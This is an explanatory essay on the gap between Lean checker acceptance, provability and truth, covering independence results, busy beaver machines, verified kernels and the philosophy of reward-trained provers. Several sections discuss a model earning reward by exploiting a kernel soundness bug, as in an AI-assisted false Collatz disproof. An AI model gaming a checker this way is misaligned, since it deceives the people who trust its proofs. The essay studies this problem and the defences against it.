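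PA can represent these ordinals by numbers, but it cannot prove that every descent through them ends. Gerhard Gentzen showed in 1936 that if all such descents end, PA is consistent. PA can prove this conditional, so if it could also prove that the descents end, it would prove Con(PA), contrary to the second incompleteness theorem. This shows only that the proof above cannot be carried out in PA, but in 1982 Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that no other proof in PA exists either, because Goodstein's theorem implies Con(PA). PA can still prove the theorem for any particular starting number, because the claim that a given sequence reaches 0 is a true Σ1 sentence.

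The argument with ordinals works in Lean without changes. PA has induction only for properties that its language can express, while Lean proofs can use arbitrary sets of numbers and ordinals directly.

Paris and Leo Harrington found an earlier example in 1977, a variant of Ramsey's theorem. Suppose we colour every pair of numbers from 1 to N red or blue. Ramsey's theorem implies that if N is large enough, there are, say, ten numbers whose pairs all have the same colour. The same holds for any number of colours and for triples and larger groups instead of pairs. Paris and Harrington added the condition that the smallest number in the chosen set must be no larger than the size of the set. Lean can prove the theorem with or without this condition, but PA can prove it only without.

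### Machines that halt only if ZFC is inconsistent

Statements beyond ZFC are harder to find, and the best-known concrete examples concern small Turing machines. A Turing machine reads and writes 0s and 1s on an endless tape, and its current state and the symbol it reads determine what it does at each step. The busy beaver number BB(n) is the largest number of steps that an n-state machine can take and still halt, starting on a tape of 0s. The first four values are 1, 6, 21 and 107.

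In 1990, the computer scientist Allen Brady predicted that nobody would ever prove that BB(5) is 47,176,870. An online collaboration, most of whose members had no academic affiliation, proved it in 2024 with Rocq, then called Coq. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes how the proof goes through 181,385,789 machines and establishes whether each one halts. General methods dealt with all but 13, which needed individual proofs. According to BusyBeaverWiki's monthly research digest, *TMBR* (2026), Marcelo Fornet used Claude to translate nearly all of the proof into Lean in July 2026, and the proof for the last machine followed on 25 July.

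Knowing BB(n) would in principle settle every Π1 sentence that an n-state machine can test. Blanchard and colleagues mention a 25-state machine, verified in Lean, that halts if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. Anyone who knew BB(25) could run the machine for BB(25) steps, and if it had not halted by then, the conjecture would be true. BB(25) is far too large for anyone to do this in practice.

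A machine can test the consistency of ZFC in the same way, by going through all derivations from its axioms and halting if one ends in 0 = 1. If ZFC is consistent, the machine never halts, but ZFC cannot prove this, so it cannot prove the value of BB for that number of states. In *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory*, Yedidia and Aaronson (2016) built the first explicit machine whose behaviour ZFC cannot settle. It has 7,910 states and searches for a counterexample to a statement about graphs. Its successors, listed in BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*, search for a contradiction in ZFC instead. The smallest known machine had 432 states from August 2025 until 11 October 2026; ten days later, the smallest had 215. Several people had used ChatGPT and Claude to find or verify smaller machines. Vladimir Reshetnikov found the 215-state machine, which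 has a Rocq proof written with Claude's help.

Part of the saving comes from searching a simpler theory than ZFC. Ligocki and House explain that the 432-state machine leaves out the axiom of choice and the axiom of regularity (which rules out sets that contain themselves). Any contradiction in ZFC translates into one in the reduced theory, so the machine still halts if and only if ZFC is inconsistent.

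Lean can prove Con(ZFC), so it can also prove that the machines searching for a contradiction in ZFC never halt, whether or not anyone has written out the proof. The same construction can be applied to Lean itself. If Lean is consistent, a machine that checks every Lean derivation and halts when one ends in 0 = 1 will run forever, but Lean cannot prove that it will.

Lean also cannot settle whether one existing machine halts. In February 2026 Matthew House built a 493-state machine that searches for a contradiction in ZFC plus the axiom that there are arbitrarily large *subtle cardinals*, which are much larger than the smallest inaccessible ones. This theory proves that ZFC∞ is consistent, so if Lean proved that House's machine never halts, it would prove its own consistency. If the theory with subtle cardinals is consistent, then, the machine runs forever and Lean cannot prove that it does.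 A model could earn a reward for proving that Reshetnikov's machine never halts, but not for proving the same of House's.

The 493 states are only an upper limit, and Lean may fail to determine BB(n) for a much smaller n. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson conjectured in 2020 that ZF cannot determine BB(20) and that PA cannot determine BB(10). After others found that BB(6) is far larger than anyone had known, Aaronson wrote in a reply to a reader of *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large* that he ought to "adjust downwards".

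### Con(Lean) and Friedman's combinatorial statements

The claim that the Lean machine never halts is equivalent to Con(Lean), the Π1 sentence that Lean is consistent. If Lean is consistent, it cannot prove Con(Lean), but a slightly stronger theory can. ZFC∞ has a separate axiom for each finite number of inaccessibles, and any one derivation can use only finitely many of these axioms. If we replace them with the single axiom that there are infinitely many inaccessibles, the resulting theory can handle all Lean derivations at once and proves Con(Lean). We could also add Con(Lean) to Lean as an axiom.

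Con(Lean) is still a statement about a formal system, and few mathematicians would ask about it for any other reason. The logician Harvey Friedman has spent decades looking for statements that resemble ordinary combinatorics but require large cardinals to prove. Yedidia and Aaronson's machine tests one of these, which they chose because coding the axioms of ZFC would have taken too many states. It concerns graphs whose points are finite sets of fractions. Whether a line joins two points depends only on the order of the fractions in them, so if a line joins {1, 3} and {2, 5}, another joins {10, 30} and {20, 50}. Roughly, Friedman's statement is that every such graph contains a large collection of points, no two joined, that includes certain points together with copies of them with every non-negative number increased by 1. He also limits how complicated the fractions can be, so a computer can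 check each case and the statement is Π1.

Friedman says that proving this requires large cardinals at about the level of subtle cardinals, which would put it well beyond what Lean can prove. If he is right, Lean also cannot prove that Yedidia and Aaronson's machine never halts. According to BusyBeaverWiki, he has not published a proof. But he has fully proved that some related statements about finite functions require large cardinals of this kind, in a paper published in the *Annals of Mathematics* in 1998.

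### How often mathematicians meet the gap

Nobody has found an arithmetic conjecture that mathematicians posed for its own sake and that Lean provably cannot settle. Friedman was looking for statements that need large cardinals, and House designed his machine to test a strong theory. Lean cannot settle the continuum hypothesis, which Georg Cantor did pose for its own sake, but it concerns infinite sets, not arithmetic.

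A better candidate is the statement that the computation of the Laver function always finishes. Richard Laver defined this function in 1992 while studying very large cardinals. FrenzyMath's *A Formalization at Large* (2026) defines it in a few lines of Python. Its first values are 0, 1, 2 and 4, and the next is too large for any computer to store. Laver's proof of the statement assumes I3, one of the strongest large-cardinal axioms. Renrui Qi used the same axiom to show that PA cannot prove the statement, and the FrenzyMath team checked his argument in Lean. This result leaves open whether Lean's own axioms are enough to prove it.

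Most of the mathematics in Lean seems to use little of Lean's strength. In the 2024 discussion, Rute estimated that Lean's library Mathlib never uses more than about four universe levels. Kevin Buzzard put the figure at five and asked why, since he thought the whole library clearly works in ZFC. Carneiro replied that simply counting levels exaggerates the strength needed, because quite trivial constructions can raise the number. But nobody in the discussion had a proof that the library stays within ZFC, and Buzzard thought it might be very hard to convince anyone of this even for one randomly chosen theorem.

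The AI proofs of 2026 are further evidence that a problem can stay open for a long time even when the usual axioms can settle it. One of them settled the Unique Games Conjecture, which is about how well computers can approximate the solutions of certain optimisation problems. In *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, Gasarch (2026) recalls that in January he still expected this to take another 10 to 20 years. The usual axioms were also enough to settle Fermat's Last Theorem, which now has a complete proof in Lean.

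These successes don't show how many problems lie beyond Lean, because only problems with proofs can appear on the list. A problem that Lean cannot settle would remain unsolved, and some simple problems are still unsolved. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* explains that finding BB(6) requires settling whether a machine called Antihydra halts. Antihydra in effect starts with 8 and keeps multiplying by 3/2, rounding down, which gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40 and so on. It halts if the odd numbers so far ever outnumber the even ones by more than two to one. If odd and even numbers turn up about equally often, as heads and tails do in coin tosses, this becomes less likely as the sequence goes on, so Antihydra almost certainly runs forever. But nobody has proved that it does, and nobody knows whether it can be proved in Lean.

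## Accepted by the checker, provable in the system, and true

Suppose a model in training submits a Lean proof that Antihydra runs forever and earns a reward for it. Four conditions might then hold:

1. Lean's kernel accepted the proof on that run.
2. The formal statement is provable in Lean's system.
3. The formal statement is true.
4. The statement people had in mind, that Antihydra runs forever, is true.

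The reward depends only on acceptance. The other conditions usually hold too, but for any two neighbours in the list, one can hold without the other. For example, if someone miscopied Antihydra's instructions into Lean, the formal statement would be about a different machine.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that repeating a simple procedure on any positive whole number eventually gives 1. If the number is even, halve it, and if it is odd, multiply it by 3 and add 1. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

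On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the conjecture. It contained no `sorry`, and Lean's kernel accepted it. A week-old version of nanoda, the main independent checker for Lean, accepted it too.

*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) traces the error to a check that the kernel failed to make on one kind of type definition. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan cut the disproof down to a short proof of `False`, Lean's name for a statement that can never hold, and reported the bug. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour later. Nanoda made the check that the kernel missed, but it lacked a different one. Its developers had already fixed that fault, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the proof. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda.

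Gopinathan's short proof of `False` is the clearest case of a checker accepting a proof of an unprovable statement, because `False` has no derivation if Lean's system is consistent. The Collatz case is less clear, since the conjecture might be false and its negation might then have a proper derivation that nobody has found. Every statement follows from `False`, so a model able to trigger the fault could have earned a reward for any statement and for its negation.

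The bug doesn't show that Lean's system is inconsistent. De Moura calls it "an implementation bug, not a hole in Lean's meta-theory". The faulty program in effect checked proofs for a different, inconsistent system. Ordinary Lean proofs could not trigger the fault, because Lean catches the mistake before it reaches the kernel. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) adds that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless explicitly asked to.

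Lawrence Paulson, who proved both incompleteness theorems in Isabelle, doubts that a second checker helps much. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he writes that he knows of no case where an independent checker detected an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported some evidence against this. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used a cybersecurity AI to look for further mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught every one the AI found. However, these mistakes came from a deliberate search rather than from a proof someone had presented as genuine.

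### Checkers with a proof of their own reliability

Another approach is to prove that the checker never accepts a proof of `False`. Joachim Breitner, who works at the Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, started on this five days after Kumar published the disproof. His first program justified each of its steps with a small proof in set theory. It could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but it was too slow for practical use because it had to produce these justifications for every proof it checked. A proof about the checker itself avoids this repeated work because it has to be done only once.

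The result was *con-leche*, which de Moura (2026) describes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* as the first Lean kernel that is written in Lean and has a consistency proof. Claude wrote the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. The proof follows Carneiro's interpretation of Lean in set theory, which turns each type into a set and each term of that type into a member of the set. In Lean, a statement is a type and a proof of it is a term of that type, so a statement with a proof becomes a set with at least one member, while `False` becomes the empty set. Claude proved that everything con-leche accepts can be interpreted this way. Con-leche therefore never accepts a proof of `False`, because such a proof would have to be a member of the empty set.

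This rules out the kind of programming mistake behind the Collatz disproof. It doesn't make checking slower either, as con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds. But the theorem is about con-leche's code, and the compiler that turns this code into a running program could have bugs. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, another programming language, and used a verification tool called Aeneas to prove that the translation, *con-ron*, carries out the same algorithm. If both programs check a proof, a compiler bug can let an error through only if both compilers have matching bugs, which de Moura considers very unlikely.

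Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, so a fault in that kernel could in principle have let through a mistake in it. Rechecking the proof with other kernels can make this less likely. The theorem also assumes that the set theory used in the interpretation is consistent. Carneiro's interpretation of the whole of Lean requires ZFC∞.

The second incompleteness theorem makes some assumption of this kind unavoidable. Suppose a checker accepts every derivation that follows Lean's rules, and Lean can prove that it does. If Lean could also prove, with no further assumption, that the checker never accepts a proof of `False`, then Lean could prove that no derivation ends in `False`, which is Con(Lean). By the second theorem, Lean would be inconsistent, and its proof about the checker would be worthless.

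A checker can avoid the assumption by accepting fewer proofs. One that rejected everything would never accept a proof of `False`. A more useful one could accept only proofs that stay within the first ten universes. Werner's and Carneiro's results imply that Lean can prove this part of its system consistent, but the proof uses universes beyond the tenth. Anyone who relies on that proof therefore has to trust a larger part of Lean than the part it proves consistent.

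### From provable to true

Even a perfect checker guarantees only that a derivation exists. Whether the statement is also true depends on Lean's axioms and rules, and a consistent system can still prove false statements, as the example of ZFC plus ¬Con(ZFC) showed.

Bresolin and Mamino ask whether somebody who believes the axioms of ZFC∞ should accept a Lean proof of the twin prime conjecture. They show that Lean and ZFC∞ prove exactly the same sentences of arithmetic, including second-order arithmetic, whose sentences can also be about sets of numbers. So if the arithmetic theorems of ZFC∞ are true, Lean's are too. Knowing only that Lean is consistent if ZFC∞ is would not settle the question, because two systems can each be consistent if the other is and still prove different theorems.

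Their proof also indicates how a program could translate Lean proofs of such sentences into set theory, where other software could check them. The translation would not show that everything ZFC∞ proves is true, but nobody has found a false arithmetic sentence that either system proves.

The known gap between provability and truth in Lean is that, if Lean is consistent, some true statements, such as Con(Lean), have no proof in it.

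### Proving the wrong statement

A formal statement can be false even when the statement it was meant to express is true. The Xena blog has a misstated version of Fermat's Last Theorem that is false only because it lets the numbers be 0. A proof of its negation is valid and has a true conclusion, but it doesn't refute Fermat's theorem, which is about positive numbers.

A suggestive name can hide this kind of mistake. *Did you prove it?*, the Lean community's guide for people who think they have proved something in Lean, warns that anyone can write a complicated statement and name it `TheRiemannHypothesis`. Lean doesn't check whether the name fits the statement.

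Sometimes the formal statement is correct but is not the result people care about. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and Buzzard counts 290 results among them with Lean code. In about 38 of these cases, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed it did, but a reader who sees Lean code next to a paper could easily assume so. Paper 194, for example, claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is instead Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard considers impressive in its own right.

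Checking a statement can also take a lot of work. Understanding a Lean theorem requires reading the definitions it uses, and Mathlib doesn't yet have all of them. One proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, depends on over 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom has proved the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, in Lean. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what that theorem means, and Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the exceptional groups.

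Buzzard thinks by far the best evidence for Axiom's statement is that it has a proof. A wrong definition of one of the groups would probably have made the classification false, and a false statement should have no proof in Lean. A proof is much weaker evidence when a mistake makes a theorem easier, for example by adding an assumption that nothing satisfies.

Several kernels can accept a proof even when the text describing it overstates what it proves. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* reports on 26 Lean files behind a website that AI agents write. Six kernels each accepted all 26 files, but the agents found and corrected thirteen passages on the site that overstated what the files prove.

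Such mismatches need not spoil a model's training, as AlphaProof's mistranslated practice problems showed. They matter more when people rely on the result.

### Four checks on the Riemann hypothesis

In the same post, dated 12 November 2026, Buzzard listed four questions to ask about any collection of Lean code, especially if an AI wrote it. Eight days later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, about 17 million lines of Lean, that he had found with Claude. The Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the next day, answered yes to Buzzard's first three questions, found no sign of the problem the fourth raised, and expressed full confidence in the proof.

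The hypothesis is about the zeta function ζ, which assigns a complex number to every complex number except 1 and is closely connected to the distribution of the primes. It is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that every other zero has real part ½. In simplified notation, the Lean statement makes this claim about each complex number s:

```
if    ζ(s) = 0
and   s ≠ 1
and   s is none of −2, −4, −6, …
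then  the real part of s is 1/2
```

**Does the formal statement match the intended one?** Checking this rules out mistakes like the one in the false version of Fermat's theorem. Alpöge used the statement already in Mathlib, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the work it comes from, and Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through the statement clause by clause. Without the clause that excludes −2, −4, −6 and so on, the statement would be false, because ζ(−2) = 0 and the real part of −2 is not ½.

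Loeffler's first version omitted the clause s ≠ 1. Functions in Lean need a value everywhere, so Lean's ζ has one at 1, although the mathematical function has none. Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out that if this value had happened to be 0, the formal hypothesis would have been false for a reason unrelated to the Riemann hypothesis itself. The value is about −0.977, and Mathlib contains a proof that it is not 0, so the clause makes no difference.

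If the code doesn't compile, there may be no complete proof to check. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors and got the same exported proof file. Compiling it takes a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory. He told the company he could make no claims about the code until he had seen it compile, and Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

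**Does the code prove the theorem as stated?** Lean lets users redefine standard symbols and add axioms, so code can compile and still prove something else. To rule this out, the community put Mathlib's statement in a separate file that used nothing from Alpöge's code, and two programs confirmed that his theorem was exactly this statement. One of them, comparator, also checks that a proof uses only permitted axioms, according to Lean's package index, Reservoir. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. A `sorry` in the proof, Lean's placeholder for a missing step, would have shown up as an extra axiom.

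**Does the code exploit a bug in the kernel?** The Collatz disproof did this. The community ran Lean's official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several independent checkers on the exported proof, and they accepted it. The export contains no code that could interfere with the checkers. An error would have to get past all these programs, including two that have been proved never to accept a false proof, given the assumption about set theory.

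Sutherland's log also includes cases where a checker did not at first accept a provable statement. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean at the time declined to check the proof because they did not support one of its type definitions. A newer version of con-leche accepted it in just over three minutes. Another checker, lean4lean, reached its step limit on five of the 175,187 files and accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit. A training program that treated these first attempts as failures would have withheld a reward for a provable theorem.

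On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, released a version of the proof that was only about 76,000 lines long. Rubinstein reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that all six kernels that come with Lean accepted it the next day.

The step from provable to true is easier for the Riemann hypothesis than for the twin prime conjecture. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to a Π1 sentence, one version of which puts an upper limit on the sum of the divisors of each whole number. A consistent system that contains basic arithmetic proves no false Π1 sentence, so a Lean proof would establish the hypothesis as long as Lean is consistent.

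### What better engineering can fix

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends comparator for the strictest checking, but says users must still trust, among other things, the kernel's code, the sandbox (the isolated environment in which comparator builds the proof), the wording of the trusted statement and the soundness of Lean's logic. Verified kernels have since addressed much of the concern about the kernel's code, and Lean's developers also want to verify parts of the compiler. Larger libraries will leave fewer new definitions to read, although a person still has to judge whether a statement expresses what was meant. No theorem limits how rare mistakes of these kinds can become.

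Gödel's theorems limit how far engineers can close the gap between provability and truth. If Lean is consistent, even a flawless checker with a flawless translation of every problem would never accept a proof of Con(Lean), the statement that Lean is consistent. Adding Con(Lean) as an axiom would not close the gap, because the new system, if consistent, could not prove its own consistency.

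## The argument that checker rewards fix only "provable in this system"

Even a flawless checker would reward only sentences that have a proof in its system. That alone doesn't show that a model trained this way can only ever mean "provable in this system", even if its output looks like ordinary mathematics. The inference from reward to meaning also needs a theory of content. Two theories would support the inference, and both explain what a state represents by what the state is good for.

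### Ramsey's chicken and Whyte's principle

In 1927 the philosopher Frank Ramsey described a chicken that avoids a certain kind of caterpillar after some unpleasant experiences. Avoiding the caterpillars is useful if and only if they are poisonous, so Ramsey suggested calling the chicken's behaviour a belief that they are poisonous, which is true if they are. More generally, a set of actions could count as a belief that p when those actions are useful if and only if p is true.

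J. T. Whyte extended the idea to all beliefs in 1990, and philosophers call the result success semantics. *Success semantics* (Nanay, 2012) quotes his principle, which is, in slightly plainer words, that a belief's truth condition is the condition that guarantees, for any desire, that the action the belief and desire would together cause will fulfil the desire.

The word "any" is important. Suppose Anna believes the cookies are in the cupboard. She opens the cupboard if she wants a cookie, and locks it if she wants to keep the cookies from her guests. Opening it would also succeed if it contained other cookies, and locking it would also succeed if her guests had already gone home. Only the cookies being in the cupboard makes sense of all the actions the belief could lead to.

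Ramsey was more cautious than Whyte. Nanay points out that Ramsey did not mean the account to cover beliefs that people express in words or other symbols, a restriction that would exclude nearly all of mathematics. In *Success Semantics*, Shojaeenejad (2017) defends a version for beliefs of any complexity, but lists as a standard objection that the theory may not apply to beliefs so far removed from action.

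### Selection by evolution and by training

Ruth Millikan, David Papineau and others hold instead that the content of a state depends on what natural selection or learning favoured it for, a view known as *teleosemantics*. Papineau's *Teleosemantics* (2016) gives the general pattern. A mechanism whose purpose is to achieve an end E responds to a state R with behaviour B. R then represents the condition C that ensures B leads to E.

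His example is the vervet monkey, which has a special alarm call for eagles. Monkeys that hear it look up, which helps them survive when an eagle is near, so the call represents an eagle. It would still represent an eagle even if clouds and low-flying aeroplanes set off most of the calls, because looking up at a cloud brings the monkeys no benefit.

Training a model can work like natural selection. Each reward strengthens the internal states that helped to earn it, and states that never help tend to disappear. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) that when developers tune a chatbot for factual accuracy, training favours some states because they carry information that makes the answers true, so those states are about the world. Their argument depends on the model's training history. They hold that if an untrained model had exactly the same parameters by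 chance, its states would represent nothing.

*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) also treats the feedback as decisive. Training a model to predict text does not penalize a false continuation as long as it is probable, but later tuning with human feedback can give the model the task of tracking the truth.

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 conference paper, disagrees about the tuning. It concludes that a model trained only on text represents statistics about which words occur together, and that tuning redirects its states towards what people believe. Raters reward the answers they think are true, whether or not they are.

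These papers are mainly about ordinary facts, and their arguments do not depend on mathematics. But the dispute has a counterpart for provers. If rewards from human raters produce states about what people believe, rewards from Lean might produce states about what Lean can prove.

### The four premises

Suppose a model accepts φ and uses it as a lemma in a long proof, planning to prove φ later. If φ has a derivation in Lean, the kernel can accept the finished proof. If φ is true but has no derivation, any proof that depends on it will be left with a `sorry` where the proof of φ should be, and will receive no reward. If Lean were unsound and could prove φ even though φ was false, the model could still be rewarded. The reward therefore seems to depend on whether φ is provable in Lean, regardless of whether it is true.

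The argument has four premises, with T standing for the checker's system:

1. The content of a state is the condition that explains the success of acts based on it.
2. In this training, success is reward.
3. What explains the reward for settling on φ is that φ is provable in T.
4. Being provable in T and being true are different conditions.

It follows that the content of the model's state is "φ is provable in T". The fourth premise follows from Gödel's theorem if T is consistent. The other premises depend on philosophy and on how training works.

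### Obstacles and necessary truths

Robert Brandom argued in 1994 that true beliefs do not guarantee success. Anna may be right about where the cookies are and still fail to get one because somebody has locked the cupboard. Whyte had already proposed in 1990 that people who act also believe nothing will get in their way, and that this belief is false when an obstacle makes them fail. Brandom objected that this saves the principle "only by trivializing it". If the extra belief is simply whatever else has to be true for the action to succeed, then its truth guarantees success by definition. Nanay adds that people need a much weaker belief in order to act, namely that they have a chance of succeeding, and this belief can be true even when they fail.

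The provability of φ doesn't guarantee a reward, because provers often meet obstacles. The model may run out of tokens, or the checker may reach its step limit, as lean4lean at first did on parts of the Riemann proof. Shojaeenejad adopts a weaker requirement from Nanay, that the truth of a belief should make success more probable. Provability meets this requirement. Truth also meets it, because in a sound system no false sentence has a proof, so finding out that φ is true makes it more likely that φ has one. González de Prado Salas (2018), in *Still Unsuccessful*, argues that even the revised versions of the theory cannot deal with unforeseen obstacles.

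Another worry is circularity. If the content of a prover's beliefs about numbers is by definition whatever explains its success, it seems empty to explain that success by saying the beliefs are true. Peter Godfrey-Smith and Nicholas Shea have raised this objection against standard teleosemantics, and Artiga argues that the theory has a satisfactory reply.

Mathematical beliefs raise a further difficulty. We can ask what would happen to the chicken if the caterpillars were harmless, but there is no possible situation in which 7 × 8 is not 56. González de Prado Salas assumes, as he says the theory's defenders do, that the content of a belief picks out the possible situations in which it is true. Every mathematical truth picks out all possible situations. So if an action is certain to succeed, 7 × 8 = 56 trivially guarantees its success, and so does Fermat's Last Theorem. We therefore cannot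 use Whyte's principle to determine which of the two a belief is about.

This is a problem for the provability reading too. Once we fix Lean's rules, whether a derivation exists is also the same in every possible situation. "Every factorial is greater than 0" and "Lean proves that every factorial is greater than 0" are both true in all of them. If we apply success semantics to one theorem at a time, it gives no reason to prefer either as the content of the model's state.

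A defender of the argument can look at the whole pattern of states instead. One rule makes the model's state about φ correct if φ is true, and another if φ is provable. The rules give different results for Con(Lean) if Lean is consistent. This repair is reasonable, but the argument then depends on whether the training gives any reason to prefer one rule where the two differ.

### Success outside the checker

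The second premise equates success with reward. In Whyte's theory, success means fulfilling a desire, and it isn't obvious that a prover has any. His account of the simplest desires may help. As Shojaeenejad explains it, such a desire is for whatever makes the desire go away and reinforces the behaviour that led there. A reward also reinforces behaviour. But imitation chocolate that tastes just like the real thing would also satisfy a desire for chocolate and reinforce the behaviour that led to it. Similarly, a proof accepted because of a kernel bug reinforces a prover's behaviour as much as a genuine one does, so if a prover has a desire of this kind, it is for accepted proofs.

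Most provers also learn from a great deal of human writing before their first reward from Lean. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest, more tentatively than they do about tuning, that learning to predict text can already produce states about something other than text. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a model trained only to predict moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found states inside it that encoded which squares held "my" pieces and which held "yours". When they changed one of these states from "yours" to "mine", the model's predictions changed to fit the altered board. In a later post on the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière write that such cases are most plausible in formally constrained domains. Mathematics is such a domain, though they don't discuss it there.

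*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) takes the opposite view. It argues that if a model that has learned to predict tokens has any beliefs, they are about statistical correlations between tokens.

If text can give a model states about numbers, the argument works only if the checker's rewards change what those states mean. The philosopher Grindrod found it odd that a relatively marginal stage of training should make the difference between having meaning and lacking it. Coelho Mollo and Millière replied that whether a stage introduces a new standard of correctness doesn't depend on how much it adds to a model's abilities. A fairly short period of training with Lean could therefore introduce Lean's standard, but it wouldn't follow that the old standard had gone.

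Developers also train models on problems with numerical answers, where the reward depends on whether the model's number matches a stored answer. Lean can prove that 7 × 8 = 56, but that proof plays no part in producing the reward. If the same internal state helps a model earn both kinds of reward, the fact that 7 × 8 is 56 is a better candidate for explaining the model's success than provability in Lean. This evidence is limited because the stored answer could also explain the success, and because Lean, if consistent, proves exactly the true equations between particular numbers, so truth and provability in Lean never differ for those equations.

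People use a model's theorems after training. Suppose a programmer removes a check for division by zero because a model has proved in Lean that every factorial is greater than 0. The program then divides by n! for many values of n and never fails, because n! is never 0. The Lean proof explains how the programmer could know this in advance, but not why the program works.

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) would give such uses priority over the training history. It holds that a system's function depends on what people design, deploy or use it to do, and that a component's function is whatever it contributes to that, even if those people don't know how the component works. For example, Roman concrete lasts in seawater because minerals in it form plate-like structures that resist cracking. The Romans didn't know about these structures, but the paper argues that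 forming them was still the minerals' function.

By this standard, if people use a model to check programs, a state in it could be about loops and factorials, regardless of what training rewarded. If people used the same model only to produce Lean code that compiles, its states might be about proofs instead.

### Flies, small dark things and accepted proofs

The third premise singles out provability as the explanation of the reward. Philosophers of mind have long disputed a similar choice about frogs. A frog snaps at small dark things that move past it. In a pond these are mostly flies, and eating flies kept the frog's ancestors alive. The brain state that triggers the snap might represent a fly, food, or just a small dark moving thing, since all three were present when snapping fed the frog's ancestors. The frog also snaps at a pellet rolled past it, and theories disagree about whether this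 is a mistake.

*The Excesses of Teleosemantics* (2020) argues that this is a general fault, because there are typically more conditions under which selection succeeds than things a state is about. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a closely related difficulty for machine learning, which is that any theory of content has to explain how a state can represent one definite thing when errors also cause that state.

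For a prover, several conditions normally hold together when a proof that relies on φ earns a reward:

- φ is true.
- φ has a derivation in Lean's system.
- φ has a derivation short enough for the model to find and the kernel to check.
- The kernel accepts the proof and prints "OK".

A simple test seems to rule out truth as the meaning that checker rewards fix. Suppose we add ¬Con(Lean) to the checker's axioms, as in the earlier example of ZFC plus ¬Con(ZFC). The facts about numbers don't change, while the model starts to earn rewards for proving that Lean is inconsistent, so the rewards follow the system rather than the numbers. But we could also leave the axioms alone and put a bug in the kernel. The rewards would then follow whatever the kernel accepts, provable or not. The same test therefore rules out provability too, and leaves only acceptance by the kernel.

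Papineau's treatment of specific functions supports the same conclusion. A component's specific function is the most immediate effect it is supposed to produce. The heart's specific function is to pump blood, although pumping blood also helps to deliver oxygen. If the lungs fail and no oxygen arrives, the heart has still performed its function. Similarly, a state that helps to get a proof past the kernel has arguably performed its function even if no derivation exists, in which case the fault lies with the kernel.

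When the frog snaps at a pellet, it gets no food, so the snap counts as a mistake under a theory that ties content to what benefited the frog's ancestors. It is harder to classify a prover's exploitation of a bug as a mistake in this way, because the prover gets the full reward and training makes the same steps more likely.

A defender of premise 3 could point out that developers build kernels to accept only genuine derivations, and step in when something else gets through. Kripner and Straka, for example, rechecked all their system's proofs after their interface to Lean had let some invalid ones pass. That is a good reason to look past the kernel's output. But Lean's users also want its theorems about numbers to be true, and they would surely demand different axioms if Lean proved a false one. If human purposes justify moving the explanation from acceptance to provability, it is hard to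 see why they would not also justify moving it to truth.

The argument against "true" was that some truths can never earn a reward, but neither can some provable sentences. Saitou and Noguchi's sentence about the length of its own proofs has a derivation, but if the bound on length is large enough, no computer could ever check one. AlphaProof's rewards also favoured shorter proofs. A content that matched the rewards exactly would be something like "φ has a proof within reach of this model and this kernel". Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that the contents of AI systems may be partly "alien" in this way, because training may make a model track features that matter for reward but match no human concept.

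Even if a model's statements meant only "provable in T", its rewards wouldn't determine which system T is. Buzzard estimated in 2024 that Mathlib never uses more than about five universe levels. If the same is true of every proof that earns the model a reward, provability in Lean with five universes explains those rewards just as well as provability in full Lean does. The two conditions differ because full Lean proves that its five-universe part is consistent, which that part cannot prove if it is consistent.

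### Rewards where truth and provability differ

The fourth premise is correct if T is consistent, but if Lean is sound, the rewards hardly reflect the difference between truth and provability. The model gets no reward for an unprovable truth, but it also gets none for a provable theorem that is still too hard for it. The argument would be stronger for the checker with ¬Con(Lean) among its axioms, because that checker would reward proofs of a falsehood, and truth could not explain those rewards.

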